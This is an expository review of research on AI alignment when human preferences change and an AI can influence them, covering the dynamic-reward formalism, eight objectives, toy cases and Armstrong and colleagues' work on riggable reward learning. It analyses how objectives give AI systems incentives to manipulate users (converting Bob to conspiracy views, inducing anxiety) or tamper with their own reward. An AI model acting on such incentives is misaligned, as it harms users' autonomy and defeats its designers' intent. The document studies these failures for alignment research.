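# Hidden assumptions behind impossibility claims for human preferences that AI can influence

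## Reward functions that an AI system can change, and eight ways to score them

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on what people want. Its standard methods represent a person's wants as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the system might do, and train the system to get the highest total it can. These methods treat the reward function as fixed, but people's preferences change as they tire of old tastes, form new convictions and are persuaded by others. An AI system that spends months recommending videos to someone, or giving them advice, can also change their preferences, and when it does, it changes the standard that its own work has to meet.

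*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. It opens with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. It is also unclear whether Alice's sincere satisfaction should count in the assistant's favour if the assistant had meanwhile been soothing her worries about her health, because its training had shown that she gives higher ratings when she is relaxed than when she is reminded to eat well. The paper compares eight rules for settling such cases and concludes, from worked counterexamples rather than a general impossibility theorem, that each rule either rewards influence the person may not want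 or rules out too much.

### Decision processes with one fixed reward function

The starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step after step. It has four parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions that the agent can take;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
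- a reward function, which gives a number to each step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies what the agent will do in every state it might reach. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward over those H steps, where "expected" means averaged over the possible random outcomes.

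*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid world in which an agent walks around and pushes rocks and diamonds. The state is the position of everything, the actions are moves, and the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Given these rules, one can calculate the best policy without asking whose opinion of diamonds counts.

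That question arose in the same work on reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues added floor tiles to their grid that let the agent rewrite its own reward function to reward rocks as well as diamonds. They examined whether an agent should score its future by its current reward function or by the ones it will have later. Carroll and colleagues replace this changeable piece of software with a person, who can also change.

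### Adding a person who can change

The result is the dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP. It keeps the states S and the actions A and adds a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states. A self is the person in one cognitive state θ, together with the reward function R_θ for that state. These reward functions replace the single one. The transition rule now gives the joint probability of the next state and the next self, given the current state, the current self and the AI's action, so one action can change the world, the person or both.

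Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is a different self. For example, a sober man has firm views about what his friends should do with his car keys when he is drunk, and he also has views about this while drunk. A step in a DR-MDP therefore has one score for each self, rather than the single score it would have in an ordinary MDP, and these scores can conflict.

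"Cognitive state" here includes anything that affects how the person judges a step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues informally define R_θ as the reward function that a good reward-learning method would infer from the person's feedback in state θ. Existing methods pick up hunger, passing moods and errors of judgment along with considered preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that a new belief or a full stomach should not generally count as a new reward function, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate out such influences, so their formalism takes no position. A new "self" in this sense can therefore be the same woman after she has eaten breakfast, with no change in her personality.

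Two assumptions simplify the analysis. The first is that the designer knows all the reward functions and how they change, which no real designer does. The second is that every self in Θ is reachable, meaning it has a non-zero chance of occurring under at least one policy of the AI.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The paper's main toy example has two selves, two actions and one state of the world, which can be ignored. Bob starts as his natural self. At each step the AI either exposes him to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural self or keeps him there. The two selves score the AI's actions as follows.

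| | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even during any period when he would have become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even during any period when he would have stopped being one.

A policy is optimal with respect to one self if it gets the highest expected total when that self's reward function scores every step. The optimum for natural Bob is constant inaction, worth 10H, and the optimum for influenced Bob is constant influence, worth 100H, so no policy is optimal for both. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable self. If some policy is optimal for all the selves, it is a natural candidate for the right one, and the person's change need not cause much trouble.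 The ambiguity depends on the reward values. If influenced Bob had scored inaction above influence, constant inaction would have been optimal for both selves.

### What the AI maximises

Under normative ambiguity, someone has to specify what the AI should aim for. The paper expresses this aim as an objective U, which assigns one number to each trajectory (the complete record of states, selves and actions). The AI then looks for the policy with the highest expected U.

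Once U is chosen, the DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP. Each state in the new MDP includes the full history so far, and the only reward is U of the whole trajectory, given at the last step. The same policies are optimal in both problems. So changing reward functions do not require a new kind of optimisation, and the difficulty is in choosing U.

According to the paper, the designer can't avoid the choice by making θ part of the state and writing a single reward function over these larger states. When the AI first influences Bob, the step begins with natural Bob and ends with influenced Bob, and the reward function still has to assign that step a number. If it uses the score of the self present when the step begins, which is the most straightforward reading, the designer has picked real-time reward, one of the eight objectives below. If it leaves open whose score to use, the designer still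 has to choose.

Some of the objectives also need a baseline for judging whether the AI influenced the person. The paper uses the no-action policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step, though the person may still change on their own. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different probability distribution over sequences of selves than the no-action policy does. This definition covers good teachers as well as manipulators. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

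Doing nothing is easy to define in Bob's case but harder in others. A recommender system, for example, has to show its users something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### The eight objectives

Let R(θ, t) be the reward that self θ gives to the AI's step at time t, let θ_t be the self present at time t, and let Σ be the sum over all H steps, from t = 0 to t = H − 1. Most of the objectives then differ only in which self scores the steps.

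**Real-time reward** is Σ R(θ_t, t). It scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. The rationale is that only the self having an experience should judge it. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

For Bob the sum works out like this. If the AI influences him at every step, natural Bob is present for the first step and scores it −100. From then on influenced Bob is present, and he gives 100 to each of the remaining H − 1 steps. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Constant inaction earns 10H. With a horizon of two steps, influence earns 0 and inaction 20. With three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. Mixed plans do not help: waiting a step before starting the influence gains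 10 and gives up 100, while stopping early leaves influenced Bob to score an inaction at −100. So from H = 3 the optimal policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist at once and keep him one. (A table in the paper's appendix lists the example as one where influence is optimal at every horizon. Under real-time reward that is a slip, since at one or two steps inaction wins, and the main text has it right.)

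**Final reward** is Σ R(θ_H, t), where θ_H is the self who exists after the last step. That self scores every step, including those from long before he existed. The rationale is that people judge best in hindsight, since they generally refine what they want over time. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer.

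With Bob, the AI's final action determines which version of him scores the whole run. If the AI ends by influencing him, influenced Bob scores it, and constant influence earns 100H. If it ends by doing nothing, natural Bob scores it, and the AI can earn at most 10H. Constant influence scores higher even when H = 1, because influenced Bob doesn't apply the penalty of 100 that natural Bob would have given the first step.

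**Initial reward** is Σ R(θ_0, t), which scores every step with the reward function the person had at the start. Ignoring later changes in the person is meant to remove the AI's incentive to cause them. A designer who learns a user's reward function once and then trains a system on it for the long run is using roughly this objective. Whether the AI influences Bob depends on his initial reward function. Natural Bob gives 10 to each inaction and −100 to each influence, so the AI leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his reward function, the optimal policy is to influence him forever, and if some accident returned him to his natural self, the AI would try to convert him again. The paper's term for this is reward lock-in.

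**Natural-shifts reward** addresses lock-in by taking into account how people would change without the AI. Its formula is Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no action) · R(θ, t). Every self scores each step, and each score is weighted by the probability that the person would have been that self at that time if the AI had done nothing. If Bob starts as his natural self, he would certainly stay that way without the AI, so only natural Bob's scores count and the optimal policy is to do nothing. The result differs from initial reward if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob then scores only the first step, because he would have returned to his natural self by the second if the AI had done nothing. The optimal policy is therefore to influence him once and then stop.

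**Constrained real-time reward** has the same formula as real-time reward, Σ R(θ_t, t), but the AI may choose only among policies that leave the sequence of selves distributed exactly as it would be if the AI took no action. Carroll and colleagues introduce this objective because real-time reward seems reasonable when the AI cannot influence the person's preferences. In Bob's case, any influence before the last step breaks the constraint because it changes who he is at the following step. Influence at the last step is allowed because no later self follows, but natural Bob is the one present then, and he scores influence at −100.

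With **myopic reward**, the AI maximises only the current step's reward, R(θ_t, t). The benefit of influence often comes from later rewards, which a myopic AI does not pursue. When Bob is natural, doing nothing gives a reward of 10 and influencing him gives −100, so the AI does nothing, Bob stays natural, and the AI faces the same choice at the next step. If Bob were already influenced, doing nothing would give −100 and influencing him would give 100, so the AI would continue to influence him.

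**Privileged reward** is Σ R(θ*, t), where θ* denotes the one reward function the designer considers correct. That function may belong to a version of the person who never appears in the trajectory, or even to one whom no policy could produce. The paper's examples include attempts to correct a user's choices for known cognitive biases and "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The formula doesn't determine which reward function to privilege. The AI does nothing if the designer privileges natural Bob's, but influences Bob at every step if the designer privileges influenced Bob's.

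### A policy that no self would veto

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, is also new in the paper. Rather than choosing which self does the scoring, it limits the AI to policies that leave no self worse off, by that self's own standards, than if the system did not exist. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when self θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) is at least as high as EU_θ(no action) for every reachable self θ. The no-action policy always meets this condition with equality, so there is always at least one policy to choose from.

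The objective also requires Pareto efficiency, a standard idea from economics, so that the AI doesn't settle for inaction when something better is available. Among the unambiguously desirable policies, the AI must pick one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Neither condition requires the selves' scores to be on a common scale, because each self compares policies only by its own scores. Real-time reward needs a common scale because it adds up rewards from different selves.

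The ParetoUD objective is useful in Taylor's case. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either career. The stuck self likes both equally, the future cook prefers cooking, and the future teacher prefers teaching, so the choice between the two careers is normatively ambiguous. But all three selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so encouraging either career is unambiguously desirable, and ParetoUD permits the AI to do so.

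Bob's selves have no such common ground. Suppose a policy is expected to influence him n times in H steps. Natural Bob, scoring the whole run, gives it 10(H − n) − 100n, which is 10H − 110n. He gives inaction 10H, so the policy passes his test only if n = 0. Influenced Bob would welcome any amount of influence, because he scores inaction at −100H and each act of influence adds 200 to that. But one objecting self is enough to rule a policy out. Inaction is therefore the only unambiguously desirable policy, so ParetoUD selects it.

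The table gives the totals for all eight objectives when Bob starts as his natural self.

| Objective | Influence at every step | Inaction at every step | Optimal policy for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 100H − 200 | 10H | Inaction if H is 1 or 2; constant influence from H = 3 |
| Final | 100H | 10H | Constant influence at any horizon |
| Initial | −100H | 10H | Inaction |
| Natural-shifts | −100H | 10H | Inaction |
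| Constrained real-time | Breaks the constraint if H > 1 | 10H | Inaction |
| Myopic (first step only) | −100 | 10 | Inaction |
| Privileged: natural Bob | −100H | 10H | Inaction |
| Privileged: influenced Bob | 100H | −100H | Constant influence |
| ParetoUD | Natural Bob's score is too low | Passes for both selves | Inaction |

Carroll and colleagues derive these policies and also judge whether they are desirable. For Bob, they mark inaction as desirable and influence as undesirable wherever each appears. They warn that these are their own normative judgments and that readers may disagree.

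## The case that no objective escapes the trade-off

Bob's case does not rule out every objective, because under most of the eight the AI leaves him alone if he starts as his natural self. Carroll and colleagues therefore use further examples to argue that these objectives are flawed too, and they call the collection "proofs of existence of failure cases".

The designer in these examples knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, so better data would not fix any objective that fails in them. Carroll and colleagues infer that preference change itself causes the difficulty, which would remain even if there were no uncertainty about what people prefer.

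### The reluctant poet

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life. Carroll and colleagues adapt the case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, the world has two states (Derek writes poetry or he doesn't), Derek has two selves (ambitious and unhappy), and the AI can encourage him or do nothing.

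Under initial reward, ambitious Derek's scores apply to every step, including those he spends as a poet who hates poetry. The best policy is therefore to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, even though the poet he becomes scores each step −10. The AI causes this change because it comes with what Derek's first self wants. This undercuts the appeal of initial reward, which was that an AI that ignores later changes in a person would have no reason to cause them. The policy would stay the same however low the unhappy poet's scores were.

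Natural-shifts reward gives the same result. Without the AI, Derek would remain an ambitious man who writes nothing, so only ambitious Derek's scores count. Under final reward, the AI encourages him until the last step and then stops, presumably because stopping brings back his ambitious self, who approves of all the time he spent as a miserable poet. Myopic reward also favours encouragement.

Real-time reward does better, since the poet's misery counts at the time he feels it, and the AI leaves Derek alone. But this objective turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It can even go against a person whose selves all agree. In another of the paper's examples, the first self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and the second self gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both want the AI to do nothing. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50 points. If the AI influences the person at every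 step except the last, it earns 0 once, then 20 eight times, then 25, for a total of 185. The AI overrides both selves because the second one scores both options higher than the first does.

A more realistic example uses the cooking video game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person cares about the score and about which job they do, putting onions into pots or delivering the soup on plates. Doing a job makes them like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes handling onions has more of their preferred work to enjoy. Under real-time or final reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until a person who likes delivering soup gives up and learns to like onions. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to stop that person from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the score, because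 they might come to like it.

### The personal trainer

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone without requiring the designer to choose which self's preferences to follow. The complaint against both objectives is that they leave people alone too much.

Diana, for example, is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana does not want to be nudged. Energised Diana wants to be nudged even when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD would both leave her on the couch. The first rules out the nudge because the nudge would change which self she is, and the second rules it out because tired Diana objects.

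Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is sometimes the whole purpose of a system, as with educational assistants and therapy chatbots. The designer of such a system must apparently choose between objectives that permit too much influence and objectives that permit almost none.

### Long and short horizons

Converting Bob earns more real-time reward than not converting him only if the horizon is at least three steps, so a short horizon might avoid the problem. Theorem 1 in the paper shows why long horizons are risky. It covers cases with a finite number of states and no randomness, in which the person has two selves, changes only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and never changes back. Suppose that after the change some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step, as scored by the new self, than any policy could earn from the old self without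 the change. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward influences the person.

The proof relies on the fact that the AI pays for the change once and collects the gain at every later step. If the old self can average at most 10 points a step, the new self averages 11, and the change costs 500 points to bring about, influence comes out ahead after a little more than 500 steps. There are only finitely many policies that avoid the influence, and each of them falls behind at some horizon, so beyond the largest of those horizons they have all lost. (Bob falls outside the theorem, because he returns to his natural self when the AI stops. The arithmetic in his case is similar.)

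Theorem 1 applies only to real-time reward, and its conditions do not depend on whether the influence is bad. They can hold as easily for a pupil who comes to love mathematics as for a man who comes to love conspiracy videos.

Short horizons also cause problems. Clickbait raises a user's reward immediately but later leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations, so it is optimal over one step but not over many. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps. Changing the horizon may remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

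### Two people with the same mathematics

All of these examples concern particular objectives. Claim 1, in an appendix, is meant to reach further. It holds that even if a case has exactly one right answer, the mathematical structure of the DR-MDP may not be enough to identify it. The argument compares Diana with Bob:

1. Tired Diana gives 10 to inaction and −100 to a nudge, and energised Diana gives −100 to inaction and 100 to a nudge. These are natural Bob's and influenced Bob's scores for inaction and conspiracy videos. The AI's actions also move Diana between her selves exactly as they move Bob between his.
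2. A general objective, one that does not mention Bob or Diana by name, has only this structure to work with. It must therefore recommend the same behaviour in both cases.
3. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that natural Bob is right about the videos and energised Diana is right about exercise. Then the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.
4. No general objective can recommend both, so it gives the wrong answer for at least one of them.

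Unlike the counterexamples, this argument applies to objectives that nobody has thought of yet.

A designer could avoid the trade-off by writing an objective that specifies which outcome to favour in each case, such as natural Bob in one and energised Diana in the other. Carroll and colleagues agree that such special-purpose objectives are easy to write for simple examples. They doubt that anyone could write one for a social media platform, where whatever the system shows may affect a user's hobbies, travel plans or political party. The platform's designer needs one general objective and has to hope that it gives acceptable results in situations nobody has examined.

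### Rewriting the problem

Theorem 2 proves that choosing U turns a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP. If there is a right way to rank trajectories, some U expresses it, and an ordinary MDP with a single fixed reward function can then represent it. The mathematical case against the objectives therefore does not rule out a correct objective. Carroll and colleagues accept that a reward function over whole histories could represent any all-things-considered verdict. But they doubt that a person has one "true" reward function of this kind, and they expect that designers could not access it in practice even if it existed.

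Theorem 2 applies only to objectives that score each trajectory, so it does not cover two of the eight as they stand. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD place conditions on policies instead. For example, if a person would have a fifty-fifty chance of changing without the AI, constrained real-time reward requires the AI to preserve those odds, and no one can tell from a single trajectory whether it has. A search for a ninth objective can therefore include objectives that do not score trajectories.

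Even if the state includes the self, the designer must still choose whose scores to use. Carroll and colleagues add that a single reward function over these larger states hides a conflict. A woman who is not being manipulated may strongly object to a future in which she is manipulated and happy about it, but the function assigns that future only one number.

The larger state does have one advantage, which is that a reward function over it can score the change from one self to another. In a DR-MDP, R_θ scores only the change in the world and the AI's action. R_θ can penalise influence if the influence is itself an action, as it is for Bob, but it cannot directly represent a preference such as "I would rather not become that person". Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that letting people rate changes to themselves might capture autonomy better.

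### Whether a ninth objective could succeed

The failure of eight objectives does not show that every objective fails. In their abstract, Carroll and colleagues conclude only that a straightforward solution "may not exist". One could write an objective by hand that gives any chosen verdict in each of the paper's examples, except where two examples have the same structure. Such an objective would be useless in new cases, but because one could be written, the counterexamples alone cannot support a general conclusion. Only Claim 1 could support one, and it has two weaknesses.

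The first is that the descriptions of Bob and Diana omit relevant facts, and Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument partly depends on this. Before deciding whether the AI should go ahead, most people would want to know whether Diana signed up for the personal trainer and whether the conspiracy videos are full of lies. Neither fact appears in the states, the selves or the transitions. If the designer adds them, the two cases no longer have the same structure, and a general objective can treat them differently.

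Carroll and colleagues have two answers to this. The first is that, in practice, nobody can record everything that matters, and methods for learning rewards may well return similar numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment. That seems right, but it is a prediction about what designers will manage to do. The second is that even the true reward functions of Bob's and Diana's selves might coincide, especially if different people's scores have no common scale. That may be so, but the scores are only one part of the description, and the state of the world could still include the fact that the videos were lies.

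The second weakness is in step 3, which assumes that the AI would be wrong to leave Diana alone. If leaving her on the couch is acceptable, an AI that does nothing in either case makes no mistake, and several of the eight objectives already recommend doing nothing in both. Carroll and colleagues do not firmly hold that leaving her alone is wrong. They say that nudging her may be paternalistic, and in their summary of the examples they rate inaction more favourably than nudging.

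### The labels on the results

That summary is a table of the optimal policies for five examples, marked by whether Carroll and colleagues find each policy desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. Some policies get a tick with a tilde in front of it, which they do not define but which presumably means "roughly desirable". The version below gives their verdicts for a person who starts as the self described in each example. It omits privileged reward, whose results depend on the self the designer picks.

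| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Undesirable | Desirable | Desirable | Hard to assess | Roughly desirable |
| Final | Undesirable | Undesirable | Desirable | Hard to assess | Roughly desirable |
| Initial | Desirable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Roughly desirable | Hard to assess |
| Natural-shifts | Desirable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Roughly desirable | Hard to assess |
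| Constrained real-time | Desirable | Desirable | Desirable | Roughly desirable | Roughly desirable |
| Myopic | Desirable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Roughly desirable | Undesirable |
| ParetoUD | Desirable | Desirable | Desirable | Roughly desirable | Hard to assess |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are never rated "undesirable", even though Carroll and colleagues show the policy that seems worst when an objective has several optimal ones. Anyone judging by the table alone would choose constrained real-time reward, under which the AI does nothing in all five cases (in the clickbait case, this means showing ordinary news).

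The charge against these two objectives is that people miss out on benefits, but the marks barely reflect this. Only the tilde on the ticks for inaction with Diana and Charlie does. ParetoUD's one "hard to assess" is for too little caution. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD permits the AI to make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Calm Charlie scores one unit at −1 and two units at 0. Anxious Charlie scores two units at −5, apparently because of the worry. But the worry lowers his score for every policy equally, so he too prefers two units to one. None of Charlie's selves can object to the change from calm to anxious.

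Taylor, who is stuck between two careers, is a better example of too much caution. If the case lasts more than one step, constrained real-time reward forbids the AI to help because helping would make Taylor a different self, even though all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome.

Nobody can construct an example like this against ParetoUD, which permits any influence that all the selves rate at least as high as inaction. When it rules out a policy in favour of doing nothing, at least one self prefers doing nothing to that policy. Anyone who calls the result too cautious is saying that this self's preference should be overridden. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if an AI can't do anything unambiguously good, its designers might reconsider whether to build it.

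Still, some of the selves with a veto have a weak claim to one. Suppose a tutoring system could bully a pupil until she hated all teaching. It would never do this, but the bullied pupil counts as reachable because some policy would produce her. She prefers no lesson to any ordinary lesson, so ParetoUD forbids the lessons. ParetoUD therefore lets an AI do less to help someone the more ways it has to damage them, which is a more serious objection than anything in the table.

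The counterexamples also depend on judgments about which policies are undesirable, and Carroll and colleagues admit that these judgments are their own. Influenced Bob is delighted with the policy they mark as undesirable. A defender of real-time reward could insist that if the scores are correct, the AI ought to convert him. If converting Bob is not a mistake, his case is no counterexample. Derek is a harder case, since his ambition was to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and some people would think that a good assistant should help him. Judging individual cases without a general rule is not inconsistent, and Carroll and colleagues note that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

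### Five premises

The case against all eight objectives also depends on five premises that one could reject. Rejecting a premise solves the problem if one rule then gives acceptable answers without a further choice between selves or standards. If the same kind of choice returns elsewhere, such as in choosing a standard, baseline or criterion, rejecting the premise has only moved the problem. (This test is not from the paper.) For example, privileging natural Bob makes the AI behave well, but the designer first has to choose natural Bob over influenced Bob, which was the original problem.

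The premises, with the parts of the argument that use them, are:

1. There is no usable outside standard, meaning a measure of what is good for the person that is not one of the selves' reward functions and that the AI cannot change. The case against privileged reward needs this premise, since Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with that objective if the designer picks a reward function that leads to good behaviour. Claim 1 needs it as well, because a standard that told Bob's case from Diana's would settle both.
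2. The selves' reward functions cannot rate a change from one self to another. Derek's and Charlie's cases use this premise, since neither man can directly score the change in himself. So does Claim 1, because Bob and Diana might feel differently about being changed even if they gave the same scores to everything else.
3. All influence counts alike, down to accidental side effects. Because of this broad definition, constrained real-time reward forbids teaching along with manipulation, which is why it seems too cautious. Theorem 1 also uses the definition, and it is a warning only if the influence in question is bad. ParetoUD does not need this premise, as it permits influence that all the selves accept.
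4. Every reachable self has equal standing, and nobody has a trusted way to compare one self's scores with another's. The definition of normative ambiguity gives every self a say, and ParetoUD gives every self a veto. The lack of trusted comparisons is a reason to reject real-time reward, which adds up scores from different selves.
5. One rule has to work in all settings. Without this premise, a bad result in Bob's case would count against using real-time reward for Bob and would leave open whether to use it for Derek. Claim 1 depends on it too, because a designer who may use different objectives for Bob and Diana can get both cases right.

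## The view that a standard outside the person's changing rewards settles the matter

In a DR-MDP, all the scores come from the person's selves, and the AI can change which self the person is. An obvious response is to add a measure that stays the same whichever self is present. If there is a fact about what is good for Bob that doesn't depend on whether he has watched the videos, the AI should do what is best for him by that measure. His selves may still disagree, but their scores are only evidence about what is good for him, and some of it is unreliable.

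A standard outside the person's changing rewards would give a designer who uses privileged reward a reason to pick one reward function over another. Carroll and colleagues' formalism allows for this, since they list informed preferences, well-being and values among the things a reward function could encode with minor changes.

### Candidates for the standard

Some philosophers define the standard by describing an ideal judge. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral judgments as claims about how an ideal observer would react. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, and has no personal stake in the matter. Richard Brandt's ideal observer, in *Ethical Theory* (1959), is well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise a normal person.

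Peter Railton applied the idea to one person's good in *Moral Realism* (1986). On his account, what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want, if that version were about to take the actual self's place. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton uses what the ideal version would want the actual self to want, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two have different needs. For example, someone who knows everything has no use for a textbook but can still want their ignorant self to read one.

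Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a similar standard. It asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He meant it for humanity as a whole, with the AI acting on the wishes that converge, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the idea can also apply to an individual. They also mention a less demanding standard, which scores every step as the person would score it with correct beliefs. Bob wouldn't need to be omniscient for this; he would only need to know that the videos are false.

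Other theories of welfare don't rest on anyone's desires. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and health, are good for people whether or not they want them. A hedonist could write the AI's objective as Σ h(s_t, θ_t), where h measures how pleasant it is to be self θ_t in state s_t. The measure h is the same for all selves, but its value depends on which self is present. This differs from privileged reward, Σ R(θ*, t), which ignores which self is present.

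The outside standard could also be the set of norms that go with a job. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people's preferences derive from their values and reasons, and that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not address whether a preference is worth having. They list preference change as one reason why an individual's preferences do not fully specify how an AI should behave. They propose instead to align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and to have the people affected agree on those standards. They think existing training data may fit this picture better than the usual one. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) restates their point, annotators who compare two chatbot answers are judging which is the better answer of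 its kind in that context, not reporting the true preferences of the people who will use the chatbot.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want richer descriptions of values, which they call thick models of value. These restrict what can count as a value without laying down which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts sentences without choosing what anyone says. They describe four kinds of restriction:

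- Values must be about the right sort of thing. For example, a designer might count only criteria that are part of living well, which would exclude getting rich as a means to something else.
- Values and norms must have a link to real practice, such as a community's acceptance of a norm.
- Values must pass a basic test of fitness. Honesty passes because it tends to be useful to many people in many situations.
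- A new value must improve on an old one, for example by correcting an error or an omission in it.

The last restriction matters for people whose preferences change, because a list of reward functions records only that Bob and Diana each went from one ranking to another. A designer who also knows why they changed may be able to tell a person who has corrected a mistake from one who has been worn down.

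Edelman and colleagues describe one implementation, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. To get past slogans, the interviewer asked what a good response would attend to. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might end up caring whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This supports the legitimacy of the process but doesn't establish that the winning values were the right ones. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

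### What a standard has to depend on

An outside standard doesn't help if the AI can alter it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise test for this. It studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting on what it has learned so far, so its actions may affect what it learns.

A learning process ρ takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives a probability to each possible reward function R. An environment μ specifies what the agent would observe in response to anything it might do. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a probability for each and updates these as it goes. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the environment alone, such that for every R and h:

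P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

On this view, the world determines which reward function is right, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled, so the process is uninfluenceable. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with.

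A process can also fall in between, being unriggable but influenceable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the child cannot change the expected outcome. But when the parents disagree, the answer still depends on which one the child asks. A chess example shows why being unriggable isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the opposite reward function while keeping its colour. The two reward functions remain equally likely, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

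Carroll and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" differently, for a setting in which no policy changes how the person's selves evolve. In Bob's setting, policies do change this, but a standard for judging what happens to him could still be uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense. The outside-standard view requires both conditions.

Armstrong and colleagues also have a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which they introduce with an envelope example. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago can't interfere with it, but an agent told to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on, it again can't interfere, because putting a message in the envelope doesn't change what would otherwise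 have been there.

These envelopes correspond to three of the eight objectives: the one from an hour ago is initial reward, the one an hour from now is final reward, and the one that would have existed without the AI is natural-shifts reward. The AI can't change the standards used by initial and natural-shifts reward, but an AI optimizing either one still pushes Derek into a life he hates. An outside standard has to be beyond the AI's influence, but that isn't enough to make it correct.

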